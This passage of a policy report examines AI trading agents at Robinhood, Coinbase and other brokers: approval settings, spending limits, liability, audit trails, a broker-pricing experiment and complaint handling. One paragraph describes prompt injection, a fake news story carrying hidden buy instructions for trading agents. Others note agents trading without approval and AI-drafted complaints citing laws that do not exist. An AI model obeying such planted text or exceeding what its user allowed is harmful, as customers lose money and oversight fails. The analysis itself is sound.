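The agent can trade only in a separate account, with money the customer has put there for it. But according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can see the balances, holdings, transactions and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. The separate account therefore limits the money the agent can trade but not the information it can leak.

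According to Robinhood (2026), the customer gets a phone notification each time the agent trades, can follow its activity in the app and can disconnect it with one tap. At first, agents could trade only shares. By November they could also trade options and cryptocurrencies, according to the comparison site Finder.

Customers need a desktop computer and some patience to set up an outside agent. In September, Robinhood announced a simpler version, Robinhood Agents, which runs inside its app. The customer names her agent, opens the separate account and picks an AI model. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration that offered two models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will let an agent repeat an instruction on a schedule or around the clock. At the end of October, Robinhood still listed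 Loops as coming soon.

The sums are small so far. Robinhood had nearly 100,000 customers with agent accounts when it published its second-quarter results. Those accounts held just over $100 million, or about $1,000 per customer. Finder put the number of customers at about 200,000 by November and their total trading at more than $1.6 billion, or about $8,000 per customer.

Robinhood (2026) reports that agents used its tools nearly 30 million times a day in late September, and looking up a price counts as a use. That is about 200 uses a day for each of the 150,000 customers at the time, and most of them could be price checks. Roberts reports the same figure as how often agents were "transacting", which seems to be a misunderstanding.

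### From approving trades to watching them

For a customer with a trading agent, the five roles that Mills describes might look like this:

| Role | What the AI does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Works as a tool | The customer asks for XYZ's price, then places the order herself |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts with her | They work out a strategy together |
| Consultant | Compares options and recommends one | The agent suggests a fund and she decides whether to buy it |
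| Approver | Prepares actions for her to authorise | The agent fills in an order and waits for her to confirm it |
| Observer | Acts continuously within agreed limits | The agent trades overnight and she reads the results at breakfast |

By default, customers of Robinhood's in-app service must approve each trade. They can turn this setting off at any time and observe the trades instead.

Outside agents started with weaker approval requirements. In its May announcement, Robinhood promised that agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate", and it warns on its support pages that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Whether customers were asked first therefore seems to have depended largely on the agent. Robinhood has since begun to add its own approval setting for outside agents, but Finder reports that some customers still didn't have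 it in November.

A customer can tell an AI agent to ask before it trades, but the agent can misread that instruction just as it can misread an instruction to buy. If the broker's own system holds the order until the customer confirms it, the agent can't skip the approval step by mistake.

Robinhood has used a stricter design for a separate product, an AI assistant that fills in orders. Under Robinhood's February 2026 terms, the assistant couldn't complete a trade until the customer had reviewed the details and pressed the final button herself.

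### 390 approvals a day

If a customer must approve every order, an agent that proposes one a minute will need 390 approvals during a 6.5-hour US stock market session. At 30 seconds each, these would take her 3 hours and 15 minutes. An agent that trades around the clock at the same pace would need 1,440 approvals a day, which would take 12 hours.

The software may well allow an order every minute, which is fast for an ordinary investor. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, let them schedule tasks as often as every minute.

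The total also understates the problem, because the requests arrive at different times. A customer who looks at her phone once an hour would find 60 orders waiting, the oldest based on an hour-old price. Thirty seconds is enough to check the share's name and the amount, but rarely enough to judge whether the trade is a good idea. Professional reviewers lose concentration when they approve one action after another, and there is no reason to expect customers to do better.

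For a customer whose agent proposes two trades a week, approval takes a minute and is well worth having, so Robinhood's default suits her. It causes difficulty for frequent traders, the customers Robinhood most wants to attract.

Approval is on by default, but Robinhood's September announcement doesn't include the number of customers who switch it off. Many frequent traders will probably do so, because they can't otherwise use some of the service's main attractions. For example, Robinhood advertises Loops as a way to look for opportunities "while you sleep", when customers can't approve orders. Hammer (2026) notes in *Robinhood bringt KI-Agenten ins Depot* that a customer who turns approval off lets the agent place orders in the background, and that Loops may carry out instructions even when prices are extremely volatile.

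Robinhood also has a financial reason to welcome more trades. At the rate market makers pay it, an agent that traded 25 shares of XYZ every minute would earn Robinhood about $24 a day. To its credit, the company made approval the default anyway.

The same agent could cost the customer much more. If she always bought at the quoted ask price and sold at the quoted bid price, each order would cost her a cent a share compared with the midpoint between the two. That is 25 cents an order, which nobody would refuse to approve, but it adds up to $97.50 a day. In a $1,000 account, she would lose almost a tenth of her money in one session, even though no single trade looked wrong.

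### Limits the agent can't change

A limit on the total would catch this without the customer having to read anything. In November the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced such limits for customers who connect their own agents. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* describes three: a maximum size for each trade, a maximum amount the agent can trade in 24 hours, and an automatic stop if the portfolio falls by a percentage the customer chooses.

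Coinbase enforces these limits on its own servers. The customer changes them through her password-protected account, so the agent can't raise them. The limits are a consumer version of the hard blocks that trading firms use. If she allows $100 per trade and $1,000 a day, an agent that malfunctions and spends $100 every minute will have to stop after ten minutes.

The automatic stop protects her less than she might expect. With a 5% threshold, an agent managing $1,000 would stop trading once the account had lost more than $50. But the account would keep what it already holds, so the loss could keep growing. The agent could no longer sell a falling coin, so someone would still have to notice the loss and decide what to do.

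eToro and Public also let customers connect outside agents, according to Roberts. Webull does too, and according to Finder, agents on Webull can trade futures, which Robinhood's can't yet. SoFi offers a more cautious tool, Composer, that carries out strategies the customer has reviewed in advance.

| Service | Who decides on each trade | What can stop a bad one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robinhood's AI assistant (February 2026 terms) | The customer | She has to confirm every order |
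| Robinhood Agents | The agent, subject to her approval unless she switches it off | Her approval, a limit on trade size and the money in the account |
| Outside agent at Robinhood | The agent, which may trade without asking if she has told it to | The money in the account and, for some customers, an approval setting |
| Outside agent at Coinbase | The agent | Limits per trade and per day, and the automatic stop |
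| SoFi's Composer | Rules she reviewed beforehand | Her review of the rules |

Size limits cannot detect whether the agent has bought the right thing. A $100 purchase of the wrong company's shares would pass all of Coinbase's checks.

### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

One of Robinhood's sample instructions asks an agent to buy $100 of ROAR, a made-up share, "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". Most people would take this to mean at most one purchase a day. But suppose the price drops 2% at 10 a.m. and stays there. An agent that checked every minute and took "every time" literally could try to buy 360 times before the market closed at 4 p.m., for a total of $36,000.

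If the account held $1,000, the money would run out after ten purchases. A customer who had to approve each order would probably question the second one. If she had switched approval off, she might not learn of the orders until she stopped for lunch and saw notifications for all ten.

Under Robinhood's disclosures, the customer assumes "all risk" for orders her agent places and is responsible for making sure it works as she intended. Robinhood disclaims responsibility for losses from the agent's decisions and says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" these agents. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) says the wording suggests that the customer is also responsible for any regulatory or criminal violations by the agent. If her agent manipulated the market, she could get into trouble for a practice she had never heard of. However, her contract with Robinhood wouldn't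 bind a regulator, which could decide for itself who was to blame.

These disclaimers are easier to defend for an agent the customer brought herself than for one Robinhood built into its app. Robinhood doesn't make the AI model, but it selects the models on offer and supplies the tools the model uses. If one of those tools reported the wrong balance and the agent relied on it to spend money, the customer could argue that Robinhood's error caused the loss, not the agent's decision. This is a realistic possibility because Robinhood gave customers wrong balances before its 2021 settlement with FINRA.

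Robinhood's general customer agreement presumably covers customers who use AI agents, since its *Disclosure Library* listed no separate agreement for them in early November. In July, the general agreement required FINRA arbitration for disputes and barred class actions, according to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory Pre-Dispute Arbitration*. Robinhood updated the agreement on 30 September, but whether that clause changed is unconfirmed.

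The average account holds about $1,000, so even recovering a total loss would pay for only a few hours of an expert's time. The usual remedy for small losses is a joint claim, but agents make that harder even where the contract allows it. Customers who gave different instructions to different models would struggle to show that the same error had harmed them all.

The customer has one advantage over Batchelar, a written record of what she asked for. In its May announcement, Robinhood promised that its support team could compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did and help resolve disputes. This is plausible for the in-app agent, since Robinhood runs the service and the employee agreement provided for it to log every prompt and action. A conversation with an outside agent takes place on another company's system, and Robinhood didn't explain in the announcement how its staff would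 see it. A customer who uses an outside agent would be wise to keep her own copy of the conversation.

In the ROAR example, the record would prove that the agent bought ten times. It wouldn't settle whether her instruction allowed that.

Customers also need to be careful where they complain. Under the employee agreement, testers were not supposed to use the agent's chat for complaints, because the agent doesn't record them or pass them on. If the customer version works the same way, a customer who types "that was wrong, undo it" may believe she has complained when she hasn't.

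**Stopping the agent.** Disconnecting an agent may do less than a trading firm's kill function. In its announcement, Robinhood presents disconnecting as a way to pause trading but doesn't promise that it cancels orders already sent. Under the employee agreement, pausing the agent did not cancel those orders. That agreement doesn't apply to customers, and what happens to their orders is unconfirmed, so the safe course is to disconnect the agent and then cancel any pending orders separately.

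Customers may be too late to cancel an agent's order or undo its trade. The general rules in Robinhood's *Cancel or replace an order* tell customers to cancel certain orders before 9:25 a.m. if they are waiting for the 9:30 opening. During a trading halt, Robinhood won't process a request to cancel an order for a fraction of a share until the halt ends. An instruction to buy $100 of a stock will often produce such an order. And if an agent buys at an absurd price at 3 a.m., its owner will probably sleep through the half-hour in which her broker could ask an exchange to cancel the trade.

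### Is the broker still responsible?

According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and that a customer who follows the agent's suggestion is much like one who asked the internet or a friend. This matters because a broker's duty to act in the customer's best interest doesn't arise if the agent's suggestion isn't the broker's recommendation.

The comparison to a friend works reasonably well for an outside agent. If brokers had to answer for everything such an agent suggested, many would probably refuse to connect it, and customers would lose the freedom to choose their own tools. The comparison works less well for the in-app agent because, unlike a friend, it can place the order, and the broker selected which agents to offer in its app.

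In June 2026 seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Bill Foster, sent the SEC's chairman a letter with 13 questions about agents (Office of Rep. Foster, 2026). They asked whether a customer's use of a third-party agent relieves a broker of any duties, such as supervising trading, keeping records and seeking the best execution for orders. They also asked what liability AI developers bear and when developers would have to register as brokers or advisers. Another question was whether the SEC has required any safeguards, such as limits on order size, transaction logs or a procedure for customer disputes.

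Together, the questions point to a possible gap. If the agent is only a tool, the broker only hosts it and the developer isn't an adviser, nobody has to check whether a trade suits the customer. A human adviser would ask when she needs the money, but the members pointed out that a model may not know such things. They also said that its output can be hard to reproduce, which would matter in a dispute because a customer who repeated her instruction to show that the agent had misread it might get a different answer.

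The members also asked about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system in text it is likely to read. A fake news story could contain a line telling trading agents to buy a particular share. The customer might never see the story, and if she approved the order, she would see only a plausible purchase.

The letter's signatories asked for answers by 31 July and urged the SEC to revisit its abandoned 2023 proposal on predictive technology. It is unconfirmed whether the SEC replied. The letter shows which questions were still open in June, but its signatories belonged to the minority party and couldn't resolve them.

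FINRA has been more specific about the risks than about who is liable. In its 2026 oversight report, it warns that agents may act without approval or exceed what a user intended, and that general-purpose agents often lack the knowledge for complex financial tasks, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. FINRA recommends that brokers build in safeguards, track what agents do and determine where people need to oversee them.

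That advice seems to conflict with Robinhood's statement that it doesn't monitor or audit its customers' agents. The two may be compatible if FINRA meant agents that a broker uses in its own business, and if an agent that a customer brings counts as part of the customer. The in-app agent doesn't fit easily into either category.

Some risks are beyond any one customer's control. If 10,000 agents read the same story and each buys $100 of a small company's shares, their combined $1 million could move the price sharply, but each owner would see only a $100 order. The members of Congress asked the SEC whether it had studied this kind of herding.

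Mills found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, but few realise that they won't have the usual formal routes to compensation if the advice goes wrong. A customer who loses money on a chatbot's suggestion may assume that the ombudsman can help, even though the chatbot's maker isn't a financial firm and the broker only followed her instructions.

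### Do agents reduce the need for expertise?

There is a good case that customers' own agents can help them understand their finances. Mills reports that only 9% of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, and sees AI as a chance to give people some of the knowledge that firms have and they lack. An agent could use a customer's own account to explain how a margin loan works, which most US investors struggle to understand, and warn her if most of her savings were in one industry.

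An agent could even help her monitor her broker. She could tell it to save the best quoted prices just before each order and compare them with the price she got. After a few hundred orders, she would know whether her prices were consistently worse than the quotes, although she wouldn't know what another market maker would have charged.

One in five UK adults is already open to letting AI make decisions for them, and Mills found that demand was strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where choices feel complex or the stakes are high. These are also the areas where people are least able to check the help they get. People may be warier of letting an agent act than of letting it advise. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports a survey about credit rather than trading, in which 63% of consumers would let an agent compare offers but only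 49% would let it submit an application.

The case against agents is that customers still need expertise, but of a less obvious kind. A customer no longer has to know how to write a trading program, but she still has to be able to judge whether a strategy is any good. Robinhood suggests that active traders could have an agent "backtest" a strategy (check how it would have performed on past prices) and then run it.

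Suppose a customer has her agent test worthless strategies, each with a 5% chance of looking successful by luck. If she tests one, she will probably see that it doesn't work, but if she tests 20 and the results are independent, the chance that at least one looks successful is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Writing 20 trading programs used to take weeks, and the effort discouraged people from trying. An agent might do it in minutes, and she would naturally put her money into the strategy that looked best.

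A good agent might warn her about this. But then she would be relying on it to find the weakness in its own work, and she would need some knowledge of statistics to judge whether the warning went far enough.

Live results won't help her much either. The Information reports that some customers are setting agents against each other to see which does better, but luck could easily decide a contest like that over a few weeks.

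She also has to judge the agent's sources, a job professional investors employ people to do. Robinhood plans to offer data from 11 companies, including one that looks for shares people are talking about on social media. An academic review cited by Finder found that trading agents built on language models could invent facts and that manipulated data could mislead them.

How much expertise a customer needs to check her trading agent's work depends on what she delegates. Anyone can check whether an agent told to spend $200 on Ford shares has done so. If the agent runs a strategy all night and loses $200, she needs to know a good deal about trading to tell whether it made a mistake or followed her instructions correctly.

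## Who can check the systems on customers' behalf?

A customer whose trading agent loses $200 overnight may not be able to tell whether the agent made a mistake, but someone with more expertise or better records might. Regulators can demand records from brokers, and researchers can test brokers by trading with them. Brokers can vet algorithms before customers use them, and an AI assistant can help a customer read her own records and file a complaint.

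How well someone can check a trading system on customers' behalf depends on how much they can see, whether they profit from the system, and whether the customer gets any money back. Regulators can see the most but rarely settle an individual customer's dispute. An AI assistant can focus on one customer's case but has access only to what the customer can show it.

### What regulators can see

US brokers must keep records of customers' orders and hand them over when regulators ask. For decades regulators requested them with questionnaires called "blue sheets", after the colour of the paper. Regulators still use an electronic version, but it covers only completed trades, so it doesn't show how an order passed between firms or whether anyone changed it on the way.

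The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) fills that gap. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to build it, and they reported it complete in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and brokers report when an order begins, each time a firm sends or receives it, and any changes, cancellations and trades. The system then links these reports into a single history of the order.

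The CAT would show when the XYZ customer's broker received her order for 25 shares, which wholesaler got it and what price she paid. A regulator could also compare the prices that customers of different brokers got on XYZ orders placed in the same second, which she has no way to do herself.

The CAT is far bigger than its designers expected. The plan the SEC approved in 2016 was based on an estimate of about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After cuts, the budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

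Privacy was the other main complaint. In January 2026 the SEC let the operators remove customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Regulators can still use a code to follow one customer's trades across brokers, but they have to ask a broker to identify the customer. The change makes little difference to detecting a faulty router, since the fault would show up in the prices, but it adds a step when a regulator wants to compensate the people affected.

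On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take direct control of the consolidated audit trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Firms would report substantially the same information as now, according to the SEC's press release (Newsfile, 2026). Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* had reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

The proposed rule would let only authorised regulatory staff use the data, and only for regulatory purposes, according to the National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. A customer trying to prove that her broker mishandled an order would still need the broker's own records. The rule would require firms to keep the data they report for at least three years, but a customer has six years to bring a FINRA claim. If she filed in the fifth year, the firm might already have deleted the details she needed, unless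 another rule required it to keep them.

### What order records leave out

The CAT shows what software did with an order but not why. Firms' reports don't include a router's forecasts, the wholesalers it rejected, or the instruction a customer typed to her AI agent. If a broker's software sold a customer's shares because it had the wrong balance for her account, the sale would look like a correct one. A regulator would need the broker's margin calculations to tell them apart.

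Order records are even less useful when software fails to act. Betterment's service sent no order when it missed a tax loss, so there was nothing to trace. An examiner could look for accounts that traded suspiciously little, but would also need to know which customers had turned the service on.

Regulators can catch many faults without knowing a model's reasons, because a pattern in the trades may be enough. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* reports that the SEC used CAT data in a case about an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. Front-running means trading ahead of another investor's order, so the sequence and timing of trades, which the CAT records, are important evidence.

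Regulators also check whether brokers review their own work. Tastytrade, an online broker, agreed to pay FINRA $850,000 over claims that it hadn't properly reviewed the quality of customers' share trades, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*. Such reviews may soon matter more because the SEC has proposed to scrap Rule 611, which makes trading venues try to prevent trades at worse prices than the best protected quotes on other venues. The SEC thinks brokers' duty to seek the best execution no longer needs this backstop. In response, FINRA asked in July for views on updating its guidance on that duty, including how the guidance should deal with generative AI, according to Mondaq's *FINRA Requests Industry Input On The Future Of Best Execution* (2026).

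### Supervising many firms at once

In the UK, Mills recommends that the FCA use AI to watch firms in near real time. This "agentic supervisory model" is only a proposal for the FCA's board to consider.

The main argument for having a regulator check the systems is that some faults are too small for any one firm to notice. Suppose 30 brokers use the same supplier's fraud model, and an update makes it wrongly block two extra customers a week at each of them. A broker could put two extra complaints down to chance, but a regulator that saw all 60 would have good reason to ask what the brokers had in common. Mills suggests tools that combine complaints, prices and customer outcomes from many firms, and others that look for risks in the models and data that firms share.

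The FCA would need firms to send it timely data in a standard form. Mills expects large firms to manage this sooner than small ones. Mills also warns that closer monitoring could discourage reasonable risk-taking if the FCA reacted to every small deviation.

The AI could recommend an inquiry or draft a request for information, but a supervisor would have to approve it. Requiring approval is sensible, but supervisors could develop the same automation bias as trading firms' staff and pay less attention to firms the AI hasn't flagged. The FCA could test for this by planting known faults in the data, as Mitchell and colleagues suggested for other reviewers.

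Even if the model worked well, it would mainly help the FCA decide where to step in. If one of the 30 brokers blocked a customer's account, the customer would still have to complain to that broker, although the FCA might get the fault fixed sooner.

### The researchers who placed 85,000 orders

Researchers can check how brokers handle orders by opening accounts and placing trades, although they can't demand brokers' records. For *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025) placed about 85,000 market orders through six accounts at five US brokers. They sent the same orders to different brokers at the same time, so any consistent difference in price had to come from how the brokers and wholesalers handled the orders.

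The experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022, and its orders were worth $16 million in total. In conference slides, Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose 128 stocks with a wide range of prices, sizes, volatility and liquidity, then added some popular ones such as Tesla and Apple. They bought a stock, sold it about half an hour later and varied which broker went first. A typical order was for about $100, but larger orders, of up to $5,000, gave similar results.

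They measured each trade by its price improvement, which is how much better the price was than the public quote, as a share of the spread. The XYZ customer, who paid $10.00 when the public quotes were $9.99 and $10.01, got a price improvement of 50%. Her price was the midpoint between the two quotes, so she effectively paid no trading cost.

The cost in the table is what the researchers lost by buying and selling at the prices they got instead of at the midpoint. It leaves out commissions, which only Interactive Brokers Pro charged.

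| Account | Average price improvement | Cost of buying and selling | Cost on $1,000 of shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2% | 0.07% | $0.72 |
| E*Trade | 36.1% | 0.20% | $1.97 |
| Fidelity | 35.8% | 0.23% | $2.34 |
| Robinhood | 26.8% | 0.31% | $3.14 |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5% | 0.44% | $4.44 |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8% | 0.46% | $4.62 |

The most expensive account cost more than six times as much as the cheapest. The gap shows how much customers could be losing without knowing it, although the ranking is too old to help anyone choose a broker today.

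Wholesalers were systematically giving different brokers different prices for the same trade. TD Ameritrade's price improvement was 22.5 percentage points higher than Robinhood's whether the two brokers sent their orders to the same wholesaler or to different ones, so the data don't support the explanation that some brokers chose better wholesalers.

Payments from wholesalers to brokers don't explain much of it either. Robinhood received about 0.12 cents a share more than TD Ameritrade, but its customers got 3.4 cents a share less in price improvement, a difference nearly 30 times as large. Fidelity took no such payments, yet its customers still got worse prices than those of TD Ameritrade, which took them. This weakens the case for blaming bad prices on these payments, at least for shares.

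A more likely reason is that some brokers' customers cost wholesalers more to trade with. A wholesaler that sells to a customer loses money if the price then rises. This happens more often if a broker's customers are well informed, or if they all buy the same stock at once. Schwarz and colleagues couldn't observe this directly for each broker, but they found that price improvement varied by more than 30 percentage points with how heavily other investors were buying in the same minute. That is enough to account for the gaps between brokers, though they call the evidence suggestive.

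If that is right, a customer may get a worse price because of how other people at her broker trade. She would have a good reason to move her account, but she couldn't point to any error by the software.

### What the public reports didn't show

US firms have to publish reports on how they handle orders. The SEC adopted Rule 605 in 2000 to help the public compare the quality of trades at different venues. Under Rule 606, brokers report where they send customers' orders and what payments they receive.

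Neither report could have revealed the gap at the time of the experiment:

- Rule 605 reports gave a wholesaler's average results for each stock but didn't separate them by broker. They also left out orders for fewer than 100 shares, and so most of the $100 orders in the experiment.
- Rule 606 reports showed which wholesalers a broker used but not, in any comprehensive way, what prices its customers got.

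The two can't be combined by looking up the average prices of the wholesalers a broker used, because the experiment showed that a wholesaler doesn't treat all brokers alike.

The SEC has since extended Rule 605 to brokers with at least 100,000 customer accounts. They had to comply from 1 August 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Grants Exemptions for Enhanced Stock Execution Reports*. Before then, a broker had to report under the rule only if it ran a trading venue, as Sommers, Blake and Ogershok explain in *SEC amendments may launch new execution disclosure era*. The new monthly reports should make large brokers easier to compare, though customers can't tell from an average whether their own order went wrong.

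Brokers could see all their own customers' trades, so they were better placed than the public to notice differences between wholesalers. Huang, Jorion and colleagues (2023), in *Who Is Minding the Store?*, studied 150,000 trades and found that some of a broker's wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others. Most brokers didn't adjust their routing, even when they were sending more orders to the expensive ones. This casts doubt on how much customers gain from the regular routing reviews that brokers must carry out. Competition did help in one respect, because existing wholesalers offered better prices after a new one entered.

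### Why one customer couldn't have found the gap

A customer at any of these brokers would have seen nothing wrong in her confirmations, because all six accounts got better prices than the public quotes on average. The XYZ customer's 50% was above the average for every account, but she could learn almost nothing about her broker from a single order, because prices vary so much from trade to trade.

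Price improvement in the experiment averaged 5.8 cents a share, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much it varied) of 17.3 cents. The difference between TD Ameritrade and Robinhood was only 3.4 cents. A customer who placed unrelated orders at both would need about 200 at each for that difference to be twice the random error in her comparison. She would need fewer if she bought the same shares from both brokers at the same moment, as the researchers did, but few customers have any reason to do that.

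She would also have gained very little, because the gap between the two brokers was about 24 cents for every $100 of shares she bought and later sold. The researchers used their own money and lost about $23,000 on the trades, according to the Olin Blog of Washington University's business school. A customer would have had to buy and later sell about $9.5 million of shares to save that much.

Researchers using this method can see only how a system handles their own accounts. They could open accounts with a tax-loss service and record which losses it missed, but this might take years. They would also miss a fault that affected only joint trust accounts unless they opened one. To test automatic liquidation, they would have to borrow money and let their accounts fall below the required minimum. Even if a study reveals customers' losses, nobody has to compensate them.

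### India's rules for brokers

India's securities regulator, SEBI, has made brokers responsible for the algorithms that retail customers use. Its February 2025 circular, reproduced in TaxGuru's *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), covers algorithms that send orders through a broker's API, a connection that lets outside software trade in a customer's account.

The provider of an algorithm must join a list approved by the exchange, and the broker must check the provider before working with it. The broker also needs the exchange's approval for each algorithm and any change to it. Every order carries a tag that identifies the algorithm that generated it. If an algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can find all its orders and use a kill switch on that algorithm alone.

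A customer who thought an algorithm had traded wrongly could ask whether it had done the same in other accounts, and the exchange could use these tags to find out.

SEBI divides algorithms into "white box" and "black box". Users can see and reproduce the logic of a white-box algorithm, such as "buy 100 shares if the price falls below 50 rupees", but not that of a black-box algorithm. Providers of black-box algorithms must register as research analysts, a profession that SEBI regulates, and keep a detailed research report on each algorithm. If they change an algorithm's logic, they must register it again and write a new report.

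The report wouldn't help a customer understand a black-box algorithm, because the circular doesn't require the provider to show it to her. But someone has to write down how the algorithm is supposed to work before anything goes wrong. If AXA Rosenberg's clients had been retail customers in India, an investigator could have compared the code with a report like this.

Customers who write their own algorithms have to register them only if they send more than 10 orders a second, according to *What SEBI's New Algo Trading Rules Mean For You*, a guide by the broker Tradejini. An agent that mistakenly bought ROAR once a minute would be far below this threshold. The threshold may protect the market from too many orders at once, but it does little to protect customers from their own agents' mistakes.

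SEBI makes the broker solely responsible for handling customers' complaints about algorithmic trading, even if another company supplied the algorithm. It treats that company as the broker's agent, so the broker can't simply send the customer there. Robinhood's terms are almost the reverse, making the customer responsible for what her agent does. Under SEBI's rules, a customer knows whom to complain to, but she isn't guaranteed compensation because the broker may reject her complaint.

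Relying on brokers is a weak safeguard because they earn more when customers trade more. They may also share subscription fees and commissions with the providers they are supposed to check. SEBI requires brokers to disclose the charges and avoid conflicts of interest, but a broker still loses income if it rejects a popular algorithm. Its responsibility for complaints gives it a reason to reject bad algorithms, but only if customers notice their losses and complain.

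SEBI planned to apply the rules from August 2025, then moved the date to October after brokers and software suppliers asked for more time. Most brokers still weren't ready, partly because the exchanges were revising the technical details as late as September. SEBI (2025) then set deadlines for registering algorithms and taking part in a test session. Brokers that missed them could not take on new customers for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026, and the rules applied to all brokers from 1 April.

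It is unconfirmed whether the rules have reduced customers' losses or improved the answers to their complaints. Customers may still need to do some checking themselves, since Tradejini advised them to verify that their provider was on the exchange's list and had the right registration.

### Can an AI assistant help with a complaint?

An AI assistant makes expertise much cheaper. If a Betterment customer's loss was too small to justify paying an expert, an assistant could have reviewed several years of her statements at little cost, estimated the tax saving she missed, and told her which records to request from the firm.

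But without a log of the scans, it could only have inferred that some were missing. It would have even less evidence for a routing complaint, because her records don't contain the prices that customers of other brokers got.

People already use AI when they pursue complaints. In evidence to Mills, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) estimated that AI had probably contributed to up to 35% of the responses it received to its initial assessments. The estimate comes from an early analysis of a small sample, so the true share could be quite different.

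The ombudsman found that AI helped some people organise their complaints or write in a second language. It was most useful for those who struggled to explain themselves. But some submissions were far too long, and some cited laws or earlier decisions that didn't exist. In some types of case, heavy use of AI also made people less willing to accept an investigator's view, so more cases went on to a final decision.

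Some paid representatives had the same problems. They answered provisional decisions of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing many mistakes. Representatives can take up to 30% of a customer's compensation, so a customer who hires one to avoid such mistakes may pay for a response that contains them.

Complaints written with AI have also caused problems in other countries. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23% on a year earlier, according to Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* (2026). It said that complaints written with AI could be irrelevant or inaccurate. The increase may have causes other than AI. Wagiet's *AI-generated complaints creating new challenges for financial ombuds in South Africa* (2026) reports that the head of the country's National Financial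 Ombud Scheme described complaints based on information that AI had made up.

These figures and accounts come from ombudsmen, who can check a doubtful claim themselves. US arbitrators rely more on what each side gives them, so organising a case well helps a customer more there, and inventing one is riskier.

Bad complaints also delay people who write good ones. Suppose an investigator can handle 20 straightforward cases a week, and a quarter of them begin to take twice as long because someone has to check false references. Those 20 cases now take as long as 25 used to, so the investigator can finish only 16 a week, and customers would wait longer even if they never used AI.

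A customer can avoid most of this by using an AI assistant to organize her evidence rather than to argue the law. A table of dates, prices and what she expected to happen is short and easy to check. *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, from the UK consumer group Which?, recommends learning about one's rights from a reputable source before asking AI to draft anything.

The customer should also consider who supplies the assistant. Her broker's assistant may have access to better records than an outside one, but the broker has a reason not to build a tool that looks hard for the broker's mistakes.

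### Access, independence and compensation

| | What they can see | Independence from the firm | What the customer can get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulators | Orders across the market, and a firm's internal records if they ask | High, though the industry funds FINRA | Compensation in some of the cases a regulator chooses to bring |
| Researchers | How a system treats their own accounts | High if they pay for the work themselves | Nothing directly, but better information for choosing a broker |
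| Brokers under SEBI's rules | Their customers' orders and which algorithms placed them | Low, because they earn money from trading | An answer from the broker, and perhaps compensation |
| AI assistants | Whatever the customer can give them | Depends on who supplies them | Help with asking a firm or an ombudsman for compensation |

Regulators have much greater access to data, but they have to know what to look for, and researchers can help with that. Schwarz and colleagues needed thousands of their own trades to show that wholesalers charged some brokers' customers more. With the CAT, the SEC could check this for every broker and see whether the gap still exists. It could also find out whether the gap depends on how a broker's customers trade, which the researchers could only estimate.

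In the UK, the Financial Ombudsman Service, rather than either of them, decides what an individual customer should get back. About three-quarters of UK financial firms use AI, but the ombudsman receives very few complaints about it and so has had little practice with automated decisions so far. AI may be causing few problems, or customers may not realise that it was involved. The Betterment case is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

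The ombudsman has asked the FCA to make firms explain clearly to the customer and the ombudsman how AI contributed to an outcome. It also wants to know what records firms must keep, and how to handle a dispute in which a customer's AI agent has dealt directly with a firm's chatbot. In such a dispute, there may be no one on either side who remembers what happened, so the ombudsman would depend entirely on the logs.

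## What would make an automated trading service open to challenge?

An ombudsman with only logs to rely on is limited to what the firm decided to record, often years before the dispute. Firms make many such choices when they design a service, and those choices can determine the outcome of a later complaint.

Researchers call a system contestable if the people it affects can challenge its decisions and get wrong ones corrected. They largely agree on what such a system needs, but they have hardly tested these ideas in trading.

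### What researchers have proposed

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, found that the right to human intervention in data protection law could fail in practice. People may lack the information they need to use it, and the human who intervenes may introduce new biases. Almada concluded that firms should plan for challenges at every stage of a system's life instead of adding a complaints procedure at the end.

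In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) worked out the steps of a challenge from 65 submissions to the Australian government about its proposed AI ethics framework. A person learns of the decision and of the right to dispute it, receives an explanation, asks for a review and gets a new outcome. Most submissions assumed that the procedures for disputing human decisions would also suit automated ones. None described in any detail how a person would request the review.

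Kaminski and Urban (2021) argued in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to contest AI decisions in the US and set out the choices lawmakers would face. One is between rules fixed in advance, such as "answer within ten days", and standards that someone has to interpret later, such as "answer within a reasonable time". Another is whether to guarantee only a procedure, such as a review, or also a result, such as a refund. A margin calculation suits fixed rules because it has one right answer. A dispute about what a customer meant by telling her AI agent to buy "every time" a price dropped needs a standard and someone to apply it.

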